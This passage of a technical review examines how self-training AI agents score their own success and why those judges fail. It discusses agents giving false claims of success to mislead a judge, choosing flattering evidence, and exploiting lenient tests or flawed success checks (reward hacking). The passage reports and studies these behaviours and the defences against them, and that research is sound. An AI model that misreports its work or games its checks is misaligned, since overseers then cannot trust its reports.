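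With $\alpha=-1$ this is the full correction, and with $\alpha=0$ it does nothing. If the model is exact and the agent reaches all its goals, the density after each round is proportional to $p_t^{1+\alpha}$, where $p_t$ is the density before it. In the door example, $\alpha=-0.5$ replaces the odds with their square root each round. Odds of 99 to 1 against an open door become about 10 to 1, then 3.2 to 1, then 1.8 to 1, so the share of open-door goals rises from 1% to 9%, 24% and 36%. The full correction would reach 50% in one round, but it is more sensitive to errors in the model. If the model gives a state a thousandth of its true probability, the full correction gives that state a thousand times too much weight, compared with about 32 times at $\alpha=-0.5$.

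Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to the uniform distribution under certain conditions. The states the agent reaches must be at least as varied as its goals, which rules out a policy that ignores its goals and stays put. The learning steps must behave smoothly, and the analysis assumes unlimited samples. A small enough correction still increases variety when the model's density estimates are inexact, as long as their logarithms correlate positively with those of the true densities.

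In simulated experiments, the goals of earlier methods collapsed to a few scenes, in which the puck was often at its starting position and the door was always closed. In a ball-pickup task, the pickup rate hardly rose after the first 100,000 steps under these methods but rose substantially under Skew-Fit. Skew-Fit was also the only method tested that made significant progress when a simulated four-legged robot had to explore a labyrinth.

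Pong and colleagues also tested Skew-Fit on a real robot that had to open a door. With RIG alone, the robot only started to open the door after five hours. With Skew-Fit, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost always after five and a half, and reached a success rate of 95%. The researchers did not rely on the robot's own scoring to measure success. They checked whether the door had reached the target angle at the end of each test.

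Skew-Fit corrects the choice of goals but leaves the judge as a distance between codes. It may help the judge indirectly, because the same autoencoder trains on the reweighted images, which include more open doors. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025) makes this connection precise by showing that Skew-Fit's weights are equivalent to a form of distributionally robust training, in which a model concentrates on the examples it currently handles worst. But the noisy television would trap this agent too, because every frame of static is rare, and the agent would keep choosing goal frames that it could never learn to produce.

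### Skills that only need to be recognisable

RIG's goals at least depict something. In DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced, a goal is at first just a label. The agent draws a skill $z$ at the start of each episode, say a number from 1 to 10, and its policy receives this number along with the state. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the number from the state. The agent's reward is

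$$r=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z),$$

where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the right skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing it. The two networks cooperate. The discriminator learns to recognise the skills, and the policy learns to make them recognisable.

With ten equally likely skills, a discriminator that guesses at random gives a reward of 0, and one that is certain and correct gives $\ln 10\approx 2.30$. At 99% certainty the reward is already 2.29. An agent could reach this level with ten skills that all stand still with one knee bent at slightly different angles, if the discriminator can distinguish the angles, and ten different ways of running would earn no more. *SCALAR* (2026) notes that such objectives can saturate once the classifier separates the skills perfectly, and that the resulting behaviours often differ only in subtle ways.

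The knee example fails because its goals are degenerate. The judge is correct that each skill is recognisable, so self-scored and true success agree.

Eysenbach and colleagues saw this weakness, so DIAYN also rewards the policy for acting as randomly as possible within each skill. If random movements make the knee wobble by several degrees, nearby angles become hard to tell apart, and the skills must differ more to stay recognisable. In a small grid world, two skills get the best possible score for recognisability whether each roams evenly over its own half of the grid or each sits in a different corner, so only the reward for randomness favours roaming.

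Simulated bodies trained this way learned substantial behaviours. A two-legged "cheetah" ran forwards and backwards and did flips, and a one-legged hopper learned to hop and dive. The "ant" walked in many curved paths, though never in a straight line. On several standard benchmarks, at least one of the skills solved the task, even though the agent had never received the task's reward. Agents can therefore learn useful skills despite the loophole, but the reward can't be used to separate those skills from useless ones, so someone has to pick them out afterwards.

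DIAYN also uses a fixed selector that draws every skill equally often. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned how often to draw each skill, which created the same feedback that kept the robot's door closed. It drew the more distinctive skills more often, so only those got enough practice to improve, and the agent soon used only a handful.

Later researchers added constraints on what counts as different:

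- **Distance.** Some methods reward skills for how far apart they are instead of whether a classifier can separate them. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) explains that these methods replace mutual information with a Wasserstein distance, which encourages wider exploration. The distance may be ordinary distance between states, or a measure that favours transitions the agent rarely achieves.
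- **Chosen features.** Eysenbach and colleagues tried showing the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, so that a twitching leg no longer counted. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) uses several discriminators, each of which sees a different part of the robot's observations and computes its own reward.
- **Examples.** *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) first trains an encoder on reference motions, then trains imitation and the discovery of new skills side by side. Other methods bring in language, or examples of desirable state changes.

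Objectives that reward distance also have a degenerate solution. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) notes that one such objective produces skills that move through the state space as fast as possible, which might not be desirable. Reference motions and hand-picked features avoid both this extreme and the knee that barely moves, but they require people to specify in advance what a worthwhile skill looks like. Meanwhile, the original mutual-information objective has spread to language models. *UpSkill* (2026) adapts it to obtain varied answers to the same problem.

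### Goals in words

A sentence can name a goal that the agent has never seen anyone reach. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses this property in IMAGINE, an ancestor of LMA3. The agent lives in a two-dimensional simulated playground with three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types. It can move around, grasp things, and make living things grow. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only if it brings them water.

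In IMAGINE, a program called the "social partner" stands in for a parent. After each episode, it describes what the agent achieved, accurately and completely, except that it never mentions 64 of the 256 achievable goals. The agent stores these descriptions as goals and uses them to train its judge, a classifier that takes a scene and a sentence and returns 1 or 0. The descriptions the partner gives are positive examples, and the known descriptions it leaves out are negative ones.

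The agent then makes up new goals by swapping words. If it knows both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable and turns "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". This method can produce 136 sentences that the partner never uses, including 56 of the 64 withheld goals. The other 80 are impossible, such as "grow red lamp", or nonsense, such as "go left right". The agent has only its own judge to rely on for all 136.

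Colas and colleagues tested the judge separately from the agent. They collected 50,000 episodes with an already trained policy, trained the judge on the final states of some episodes, and tested it on states from others. The measure was the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the judge's passes that are correct and $R$ is the share of true successes that it passes. The judge scored 0.98 on goals that the partner had described and 0.64 on the withheld ones, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If its two kinds of error were balanced, a score of 0.64 would mean that 36% of its passes were false.

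The score may overstate how well the judge performs, because it covers the withheld goals, all of which are achievable, and leaves out impossible ones like growing a lamp, where every pass would be a false positive. The data also came from a different policy than the one that would later train against the judge. Colas and colleagues give a similar warning about a second test, which tracked the judge during the agent's training. They say its scores might not reflect how well the judge was generalising, because another policy had produced the test data.

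Even so, practising on imagined goals raised the agents' success rate on the withheld goals from 51% to 76%. The partner's program had the rules of the playground built in, so these are true success rates.

A judge can correctly score a goal that neither it nor the agent has been taught, such as growing plants. The partner described growing animals but never growing plants. At first the agents treated plants like animals and brought them food as often as water. The judge passed only the attempts with water, and the agents gradually learned to bring more of it. An inspection of the network suggests why. For "grow" goals, the judge attends mainly to the change in an object's size, which is the same sign of success for a bush as for a dog, so it could recognise growth without having learned what causes it.

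The judge did poorly on flower goals. The partner never used the word "flower", so the judge had to infer its meaning from the fact that the word matched no known object. The agents didn't learn these goals, partly because of the judge's errors and partly because they couldn't imagine the goals, since word-swapping can't produce a word that the agent has never heard.

Impossible goals also did damage in another way. In one experiment, Colas and colleagues replaced the imagined goals outside the withheld set with twice as many goals made of random words from the agent's vocabulary. The agents still explored more widely than agents without imagination, but they were no longer significantly better at the withheld goals. They also interacted less with the things the partner described, because they spent time on meaningless goals. Under the normal method, agents brought food and water to furniture.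 Colas and colleagues count this as exploration and compare it to a child feeding a doll, but the count doesn't show how often the judge scored the furniture as having grown.

They suggest training several judges and keeping only the goals on which the judges agree, though they didn't test this. Disagreement would probably expose much of the nonsense, but it would help less with an error that all the judges had learned from the same descriptions.

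Teodorescu and colleagues later argued for moving such agents into text worlds, where a goal and the evidence that it was met are both in words, so they are easier to compare. LMA3 uses a text world and replaces the judge trained from scratch with a pretrained language model.

### A detector is weakest where the agent is newest

These systems share a weakness that comes from training the judge and the behaviour on the same data. Let $d(x)$ be the frequency of situation $x$ in the judge's training data, $d'(x)$ its frequency in the agent's new practice, and $\varepsilon(x)$ the judge's error rate there. Then

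$$\sum_x d'(x)\,\varepsilon(x)\;\le\;\max_x\frac{d'(x)}{d(x)}\;\sum_x d(x)\,\varepsilon(x).$$

A judge that errs on 2% of familiar situations may err on 40% of new practice if the situations it misjudges have become twenty times more common. Where $d(x)=0$, the ratio has no limit, so a low error rate on old data doesn't guarantee a low one on new practice. Nair and colleagues describe the same problem in RIG. As the policy improves, it may reach places that were absent from the autoencoder's training data, and the codes there can be arbitrary.

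Whether this leads to false passes or false failures depends on the judge. An arbitrary code may happen to lie near the goal's code, which produces a false pass. DIAYN tends to produce false failures instead. If the discriminator has not been trained on a state and gives all ten skills equal probability, the reward there is 0, less than the agent earns in familiar states. The agent then has a reason to stay where its skills are already recognisable, even if the new state would be better for learning.

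Selection rules that favour novelty make matters worse, because they send the agent to the situations that the judge knows least about.

Retraining the judge on new experience helps only if that experience contains the information the judge lacks. RIG regularly retrains its autoencoder on recent images, which improves performance, but the new images don't record whether the agent met its goals. IMAGINE retrains its judge every 1,200 episodes and stops each round when the F1 score on a held-out fifth of those episodes no longer improves. The held-out episodes are labeled only for goals the partner has described. A judge could therefore pass this check with a score of 0.98 while scoring 0.64 on goals the agent had imagined.

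## Language models as judges of self-set goals

IMAGINE's judge learned only from one agent's experience and a simulated partner's descriptions. A pretrained language model has already learned from enough text about kitchens to distinguish a sliced potato from a roasted one before the agent has touched either. In 2023, Colas and colleagues used this knowledge in LMA3, where a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, proposed goals, relabelled past behaviour and judged success. That model is now old, but LMA3 is still worth studying because its designers compared the model's judgements of success with human ones, and because newer agents rely on similar judges.

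### How LMA3 works

The kitchen is the same at the start of every episode, and an action always has the same effect, so LMA3 does not need a neural network for its policy. It keeps a dictionary that pairs each goal description with a sequence of actions, and it replays the sequence to achieve the goal again.

Training lasts 10,000 episodes. In the first, the agent acts at random. For the next 4,000 it practises goals that it draws uniformly from its dictionary. After that, each episode has four steps:

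1. The model names a new goal and chooses two to four steps towards it from a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has reached before.
2. The agent replays the stored sequences for those steps in order. One time in five, it cuts the last sequence short at a random point. It then takes random actions, with a preference for rare ones.
3. The model relabels the episode, then checks its new labels and rules on the proposed goal and its steps.
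4. The agent stores the actions that led to each newly described goal. If the dictionary already holds a sequence for that goal, the agent keeps the shorter one.

The judge's prompt includes worked examples of goals that should fail, such as "cook an omelet", which is impossible because the game has no omelets, and "do xx", which is meaningless.

LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in this way. This number overstates the variety because it counts different wordings of the same goal separately, such as picking up an apple and grabbing it. It also depends on the prompt. When Colas and colleagues replaced 11 simple examples in the relabelling prompt with more abstract ones, the agent found a wider range of goals, and the difference lasted.

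The goals that the model proposed in advance were much narrower. All of them asked the agent to prepare some kind of recipe, such as a vegetarian one, a colourful one or one with particular ingredients. Colas and colleagues say this is because the kitchen offers little else to do. But when the same model described what the agent had already done in that kitchen, it came up with goals such as packing potatoes and apples into the dishwasher. The kitchen evidently allowed more than recipes, so the narrowness probably came at least partly from the model's assumptions about what people do in kitchens.

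To check the agent without relying on its own judge, the researchers programmed an exact test for each of their 69 handwritten goals, such as slicing the yellow potato or opening the fridge. At the end of training, LMA3 succeeded on 98% of them, compared with 100% for an agent trained on those goals with accurate rewards. However, LMA3 reached 98% only after an accurate program had searched its stored sequences and relabelled the ones that met the 69 goals. Its score was lower before that because the language model had often described something else that happened in the same episode. The 98% therefore measures how many of the goals the agent had achieved at some point, not how accurate its own labels were.

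### What a 9% error rate means

LMA3's judge has estimated false-negative and false-positive rates of 9% each, based on 100 trajectories that people had labelled, 56 as successes and 44 as failures. The judge missed about five of the successes and passed about four of the failures. With only about four false positives, a standard 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 3% to 22%.

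How many of the agent's passes are real depends on how hard its goals are. With $t$ again for the true success rate, $m$ for missed successes and $f$ for passed failures,

$$\text{share of passes that are real}=\frac{t(1-m)}{t(1-m)+(1-t)f}.$$

The table applies this formula to LMA3's judge and to an imaginary better one that errs 2% of the time in each direction.

| True success rate | Attempts passed, 9% errors | Passes that are real, 9% errors | Passes that are real, 2% errors |
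|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 5% | 13% | 35% | 72% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 33% |

A pass from LMA3's judge multiplies the odds of success by $0.91/0.09$, or about ten. An attempt with even odds before the pass very probably succeeded, but one with odds of 1 to 99 probably still failed. At a true success rate of 5%, about 65% of passes would be real successes if the judge's false-positive rate were at the bottom of its confidence interval, and about 18% if it were at the top. Designers who know the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates can correct the average success rate, but that correction doesn't show which passes the agent should learn from.

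These figures are less worrying for relabelled goals than for proposed ones. The model writes a relabelled goal to describe what has just happened, so most of these descriptions should be true. If a fifth of them are wrong and the judge's errors are independent of the relabeller's, only about 2.4% of the descriptions that pass would be wrong. This may explain how LMA3, which fills its dictionary from relabelled goals, could learn so much from an unreliable judge. A newly proposed goal is less likely to have been met, since the agent may not know how to achieve it.

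The worst case is a goal that nobody could achieve. Imagine an agent that counts a goal as mastered after a single pass, and suppose it tries an impossible goal 20 times. If the judge's errors are independent, the probability of at least one pass is

$$1-0.91^{20}\approx 0.85.$$

With the better judge, the figure would still be 33%. An agent that keeps trying will therefore probably come to list most of its impossible goals as things it can do.

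Real errors are unlikely to be independent. LMA3's judge runs at temperature zero, which makes the model give its most probable answer, so an identical transcript should normally get an identical verdict. Some goals will also be more confusing than others. Suppose the judge wrongly passes one tenth of impossible goals 90% of the time and never passes the rest. The average false-positive rate is still 9%, but after 20 attempts at each goal, only about 10% of the goals have been passed, instead of the 85% expected with independent errors. Those goals are harder to remove, however, because the same judge would pass them again 90% of the time on a recheck.

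### How a false solution can replace a real one

LMA3's rule of keeping the shortest sequence removes wasted moves when the judge is accurate, but it can delete a skill the agent had if the judge makes a mistake. Suppose the dictionary contains a nine-action sequence that slices and roasts a potato. In a later episode, the agent only roasts one, which takes six actions, but the model describes the result as a sliced, roasted potato and then confirms its own description. The agent replaces the nine-action sequence with the six-action one, and it won't recover the correct sequence later because the rule doesn't let a longer sequence replace a shorter one.

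This is an inference from the rule, because Colas and colleagues don't report how often it happened. But their prompt includes an example with the kind of mistake that could cause it. The player picks up a potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85, yet the sample answer says the player had cut the potato by step 84. If the agent stored only the actions up to step 84, it would keep a sequence that ends with a whole potato. The agent would prefer this sequence because it is one action shorter than the correct one.

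Mistakes in the dictionary also spread, because the model builds new goals out of stored ones. If each stored sequence has an independent 91% chance of working, the chance that all the steps of a four-step goal work is only 69%.

### When the actor and the judge share a model

LMA3 uses the same model, reading the same transcript, as both relabeler and judge, so the second check is weaker than it looks. A model that counts frying as roasting when it relabels will make the same mistake when it judges.

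The problem becomes more serious when a language model also chooses the actions. For example, an agent trying to publish a post on a website might click "save" and stop because its model treats saving as publishing. A judge built on the same model may well make the same mistake and pass the attempt. Because an agent tends to stop when its own model classifies the goal as met, its failures are the ones that such a judge is likely to miss. A false-positive rate measured on another agent's failures could therefore underestimate the rate for this one.

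*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a recent Google DeepMind agent with this structure that plays three-dimensional video games. It sees only the picture on the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. In new worlds, Google's Gemini model sets it tasks and scores its attempts, and the agent learns new skills from the scores. The agent is a smaller Gemini model, fine-tuned mostly on recordings of people playing. Because separate models set the tasks, act and judge, training the agent doesn't alter its judge, but models from the same family may still share blind spots.

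SIMA 2 also practises in photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, generates as the agent moves. In an ordinary game, a program could check the game's record of what the player is carrying, but a world that exists only as generated images presumably has no such record. The judge's reading of those images is therefore hard to check except against a human's reading.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, explored six websites, invented 3,000 tasks, attempted them and judged its own attempts. The judge passed 2,322 attempts, or 77%, and Lù and Reddy trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on those. On WebArena, a benchmark with human-written tasks for the same websites, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.2%. The gap of 26 percentage points could come from the judge passing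 failed attempts, from the model setting itself easier tasks, or from both, so it doesn't measure the judge's error.

Lù and Reddy did not check the judge against human labels, because building an annotation tool for long web sessions would have taken substantial work, so the number of false positives among the 2,322 passed attempts is unknown. They did test whether the judge's selection improved training. The small model scored 31.0% on WebArena before training, 41.5% after training on the attempts that passed, and 37.0% after training on nearly all the attempts. The judge therefore seems to have removed attempts that made training less effective, though the difference of 4.5 percentage points is only 17 of the benchmark's 381 tasks. Training on a random selection of 715 passed attempts would take less compute, and a training set of that size also gave 37.0%.

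The 77% pass rate may partly explain why the filter helped. If the teacher truly succeeded on 80% of its tasks, 98% of passes would be real successes, even with LMA3's judge. If the teacher succeeded on only 20%, 72% of passes would be real. A judge with the same error rates can therefore filter well for a strong model on familiar tasks and much less well for a beginner.

A judge may also have a self-preference, judging its own model's work more leniently than equally bad work by another model. This differs from a shared blind spot, where the judge would make the same mistake whichever model produced the attempt. To separate the two, researchers would need attempts at the same goals by several models, human labels for every attempt, and the judge's false-positive rate for each model.

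LMA3's test can't provide this comparison because it covers only one agent, whose actions came from a dictionary and a random-number generator instead of the language model. The model reviewed its own goals and descriptions, but not its own actions. In Lù and Reddy's experiment, Gemini 3 Pro did review its own actions, but without human labels we can't tell whether it scored them too leniently. Self-preference is thus a plausible source of false positives when agents judge their own actions, but neither experiment shows how large its effect is.

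### Keeping the agent's claims away from the judge

One simple defence is to hide the agent's commentary from the judge. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained agents that operate computers and phones through the screen. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, generated new tasks from a random starting screen and some example tasks. After each attempt, a judge of the same type scored the screenshots 1 for success or 0 for failure.

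The judge received every screenshot, because some tasks can only be judged by comparing the screen before and after an action. It did not receive the agent's written responses. An agent may say that it has changed a setting when it hasn't, and Yang and colleagues warn that such claims can mislead the judge into passing a failure. Removing the responses doesn't help if the screen is misleading, for instance if a button changes colour before the change has been saved.

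Their experiments found that false positives did more damage to training than false negatives. The likely reason, they suggest, is that a positive reward tells the agent what to do, while a negative one only rules out one of many possibilities. The training method points to a further reason. It is a version of GRPO, in which the agent makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how each compares with the rest of the group. The advantage of attempt $i$, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

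$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose all eight attempts at a hard task fail and the judge wrongly passes one. That attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so training pushes the agent towards the failed attempt that the judge passed. With a false-positive rate of 9%, 53% of groups of eight attempts at an impossible task would include at least one false pass. Now suppose one of the eight attempts succeeds but the judge wrongly fails it. All eight then get the same reward, 0, so the agent learns nothing from the group. On easy tasks, where most attempts succeed, a false negative can do similar harm to a false positive by discouraging a good attempt.

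ZeroGUI also defends against impossible tasks by deliberately generating some and training the agent to answer "FAIL" to them. This gives the agent a correct response to a goal that it can't achieve, but it works only when the model that writes the tasks can identify the impossible ones.

ZeroGUI raised two agents' success rates on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks, by 14% and 63% relative to their starting scores. OSWorld checks outcomes with scripts, so the agents couldn't have made these gains just by fooling the judge. In a second stage of training, however, the agents practise on the benchmark's own tasks, with rewards from the judge. Gains from that stage are evidence that the judge's rewards are useful, but weaker evidence that the agents will do better on tasks they haven't practised.

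### Giving the judge an answer to compare with

A judge relies less on its own opinion when it has a correct solution to consult. *AgentEvolver*, by Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025), obtains such solutions by exploring first and inventing the tasks afterwards. A language model tries out the tools in a new software environment. A model then uses the record of those actions to write a task they would solve, and extracts the essential steps as a reference solution. For example, if exploration involved finding a song and adding it to a playlist, the task could be to add that song to the playlist, and the reference solution would be to search for it and add it.

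The system then runs each reference solution in the environment and discards the task if the solution fails. This removes many impossible tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining solutions do what their tasks ask. If the task is to add the song to a new playlist but the reference solution adds it to an old one, every step may still run without an error. The judge would then be comparing the agent's work with a wrong answer, and might give a poor score to an agent that followed the instruction.

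When the agent attempts a task, the judge checks whether its actions cover the essential steps of the reference solution or do something equivalent. Attempts with irrelevant, invented or needlessly repeated steps get zero. Other attempts get a score in a high range if correct and a low range if incorrect, adjusted for efficiency and smaller errors. The judge, Qwen3-235B, is far larger than the agents it judges, which have 7 or 14 billion parameters, but they all belong to the Qwen family.

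Zhai and colleagues tested the judge by training agents with different versions of it. When the judge had neither scoring rules nor reference solutions, the agent barely improved, even though its tasks were good. Adding the rules helped significantly, and adding the reference solutions brought the agent close to the level it reached with human-made training data. These results are good evidence that the judge's design matters, but they don't measure its false-positive rate, since a judge can help an agent improve while still passing many failures.

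The agents' final scores came from programs that check the outcome. The table shows average success on AppWorld and BFCL v3, two benchmarks in which agents use software tools to complete tasks.

| Agent and training tasks | AppWorld | BFCL v3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, no training | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 7 billion, invented tasks | 23.2% | 49.0% |
| 7 billion, original tasks | 16.1% | 58.8% |
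| 14 billion parameters, no training | 18.0% | 41.6% |
| 14 billion, invented tasks | 44.3% | 60.3% |
| 14 billion, original tasks | 46.1% | 68.6% |

The agents clearly learned from invented tasks, and in one case more than they did from the original tasks. On BFCL v3, agents trained on invented tasks scored about 8 to 10 percentage points lower than those trained on the original tasks. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gap came from the judge and how much from the tasks.

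AgentEvolver has a second judge that marks each step of an attempt as good or bad, so the agent can learn which actions mattered. Adding this judge raised scores further, but its prompt includes the first judge's overall score, so it isn't an independent check. If that score is positive, the prompt instructs the second judge to mark every step that contributed to the solution as good. When the first judge gives a failed attempt a positive score, the second may credit the steps that caused the failure.

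Lù and Reddy gave their judge a lighter form of help, a hint about each task's expected result, such as that the repository should contain a new file with a certain name. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the hint along with the task, before the agent's attempt, so the agent could not influence it. The agent also never saw the hint. In a comparison with 600 attempts, the small model scored 37.8% on WebArena after training with hints and 35.4% after training without them. The difference is nine tasks, which could be due to chance.

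### Asking the judge several times

Designers can also ask a judge for several verdicts. ZeroGUI queries its judge repeatedly and passes an attempt if most answers are yes or, in a stricter version, if all are. If the errors are independent, requiring a unanimous vote from three copies of LMA3's judge would reduce the false-positive rate from 9% to $0.09^3$, or about 0.07%. At a true success rate of 5%, 98% of the passes would then be real, up from 35% with a single verdict. The vote would also reject about 25% of real successes instead of 9%. Yang and colleagues think this kind of trade is worthwhile because false negatives do less damage.

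But the three copies use the same model to read the same screenshots, so many of their errors will coincide. Suppose the judge consistently misreads 6% of failures as successes, and its other false positives are random. Requiring a unanimous vote removes almost all the random false positives but none of the consistent ones, which leaves a false-positive rate of about 6%. If 5% of attempts truly succeed, only about 40% of passes would then be real. Votes from unrelated models should help more, as long as the models don't all misread the same kind of screen.

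### Fresh evidence and fresh training

Other defences change what the judge can find out. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey several in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*. In a system called ProRe, the judge sends other agents into the live environment to look for evidence, so it doesn't have to rely on a record of the attempt. For example, an agent can open the settings page to see whether the change is there. Because the page shows the actual setting, this check can expose a shared misunderstanding that no number of votes would reveal.

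SmartSnap takes the opposite approach and trains the agent to collect screenshots that prove its success. The judge then examines a few relevant images instead of a long, confusing record. However, the agent now chooses the evidence used to judge it. Training could teach it to take the screenshots most likely to convince the judge, which is good only if the judge can't be convinced when the agent has failed.

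Like the learned detectors, these judges can become less accurate as the agent's behaviour changes. WebRL, a system for web agents, therefore trains its reward model on trajectories from the current agent. According to Hu and colleagues, this reduces the mismatch that an agent could otherwise exploit.

Fresh trajectories still need accurate labels. If the old judge labels them, the new judge will learn to count the old one's false positives as successes. The agent may also find different mistakes to exploit in each new judge before the next update. Hu and colleagues conclude that keeping a judge reliable while an agent continues to train against it is an unsolved problem.

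## Success tests that the agent writes as code

Designers can have a model write a program in advance that checks whether the agent has met the goal, instead of asking a model for a verdict after each attempt. If the goal is to cancel an order, the program can look the order up in the shop's database and return 1 if its status is "cancelled" and 0 otherwise. The same final state normally gets the same verdict, and the agent can't get a pass by arguing that it succeeded. People can also read the program to see exactly what it requires.

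However, the program may test the wrong thing. If it looks up the wrong order, it will give the same wrong verdict every time it runs.

### Tasks that come with tests

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two roles. It explored an environment and wrote tasks as the challenger, then attempted them as the executor and trained on the attempts that passed. The four environments were a set of calculation tools, a collection of web pages, and simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

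In the shop, the challenger starts with a customer's user ID. It looks up the customer's account, then their orders and the products in them, to find out what the customer could return or exchange. It then writes a task with four parts:

- **An instruction**, such as to return a skateboard and refund the money through PayPal.
- **A verification function**, which looks up the order after the attempt and returns true or false.
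- **An example solution**, the commands that would carry out the instruction.
- **Three failure cases**, near misses that the function should reject, such as a refund to the wrong account.

An automatic checker resets the database and runs all the code. It accepts the task only if the example solution passes the test and every failure case fails it. Otherwise, it returns the error to the challenger, which can revise the task.

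### A faulty test for a sorted list

Suppose the goal is "return the list sorted", but the test checks only that the output is as long as the input. A program that returns its input unchanged will pass. The example solution sorts the list correctly and also passes, so it doesn't expose the problem. If one of the three failure cases returns the input unchanged, the test will wrongly pass it, and the checker will reject the task. But if all three drop items from the list, the test will correctly fail them, and the checker won't detect the fault.

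Suppose the challenger improves the test by also checking that no item is smaller than the one before it. The table shows the results for the input 3, 1, 2.

| Output | Role in the task | Length test | Length and order test | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Example solution | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| 3, 1, 2 | Failure case | Pass | Fail | No |
| 3, 2, 1 | Failure case | Pass | Fail | No |
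| Empty list | Failure case | Fail | Fail | No |
| 0, 0, 0 | None | Pass | Pass | No |

The checker accepts the improved task, although a program that always returns zeros would pass its test. The challenger's failure cases included lists that were too short or in the wrong order, but none whose items had changed. Because the challenger wrote both the test and the failure cases, both have the same gap. A failure case written by someone else might have exposed it.

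The skateboard task, which Zhou and colleagues present as an example of high quality, seems to have a similar gap. Its test checks that the skateboard is the first item on the return list, but not that it is the only one, so an agent that also returned something else from the order could pass.

### What the filters removed

Only 47.7% of the challenger's tasks had a test that ran. Also requiring the example solution to pass left 9.5%, and the final filter, which required the failure cases to fail, left 5.2%.

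To see how good the remaining tasks were, one of the researchers labelled 50 attempts at shop tasks for each version of the system. Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that didn't exist, but it increased the number of false positives because the tests were lenient. In one task, the customer wanted to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, but the test checked only that the order's status had changed to "item modified", so an exchange for the wrong item would pass. Some tests passed even when the agent did nothing.

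Lenient tests were rare at first, but this filter makes them more common because the example solution nearly always passes them. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 tests accept almost anything, and the example solution passes 16% of the other 950. The filter then keeps 202 tasks, about the same proportion as in the experiment, and the share of tasks with lenient tests rises from 5% to 25%.

After Zhou and colleagues added failure cases, they found no false positives among the 50 attempts. This is encouraging, but the sample may have contained few passes to check, since the model succeeded on only 8.9% of the benchmark's shop tasks before training.

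Many tasks were still impossible because their instructions left out necessary information. For example, a customer might want to return "one of my latest orders" without saying which. Such tasks waste practice attempts, but they do limited harm here because the executor trains only on attempts that pass.

The table shows success rates on benchmark tasks that the challenger didn't write. In PAE, the comparison system, the same model proposes tasks without exploring first and then judges the attempts.

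| Environment | Before training | PAE (model as judge) | Self-Challenging (written tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web pages | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Shop | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average nearly doubled, mostly because of the web pages. Some of the advantage over PAE probably comes from exploring before writing tasks. In a second experiment, a larger model supplied the attempts, and the small model trained on all of them, whether or not they passed. Self-Challenging's lead over PAE was then only 2.1 percentage points, compared with 10.6 in the table. The verdicts from the written tests therefore seem to have helped, though the larger model may also have coped better with PAE's vague tasks.

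The benchmark's own tests could also be lenient. An agent that took no action passed 40% of the airline tasks, so Zhou and colleagues removed those from their experiments.

### Writing the whole practice world

A model can write the environment as well as the test. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had a language model invent tasks for a simulated robot and write the code for each task, including the objects, their movements and the reward. The model also wrote a separate success check. If the task is to run forward, the reward might favour speed and natural leg movements, while the success check only tests whether the robot has passed a certain point.

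Faldor and colleagues argue that the success check is less vulnerable to reward hacking because the robot doesn't train on it. This removes direct pressure to exploit the check, but the check can still be wrong. In one generated task, the robot must clear a building site by putting bricks, metal and wood into the correct bins. The code makes the bins solid blocks, so nothing fits inside them. It counts a piece as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once the piece then touches the right bin. A robot could pass by pushing each piece against the right bin and returning to its starting position. No robot exploited this flaw, because the task comes from a run in which the researchers trained no robot and assumed that every task could be completed.

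In one run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, according to the success checks. A study with 50 participants found that the checks agreed with human judgements 72.7% of the time. Agreement would be about 60% by chance if people and checks each passed 16 attempts in 22 at random. The agreement rate also doesn't show how many of the disagreements were false positives.

Faldor and colleagues chose code because the vision-language models they tried as judges weren't accurate enough. They acknowledge that code doesn't suit some goals, such as arranging boxes to resemble an elephant, which a person can judge at a glance.

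### Choosing goals by whether the agent can learn them

*Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which a language model writes each goal as a reward function, guided by estimates of the goal's difficulty and learnability. The system trains one agent on all its goals and selects them by learning progress, whereas OMNI-EPIC trains a separate specialist for each task. In preliminary experiments, the system generated a higher proportion of learnable goals than a version of OMNI-EPIC adapted for a single agent.

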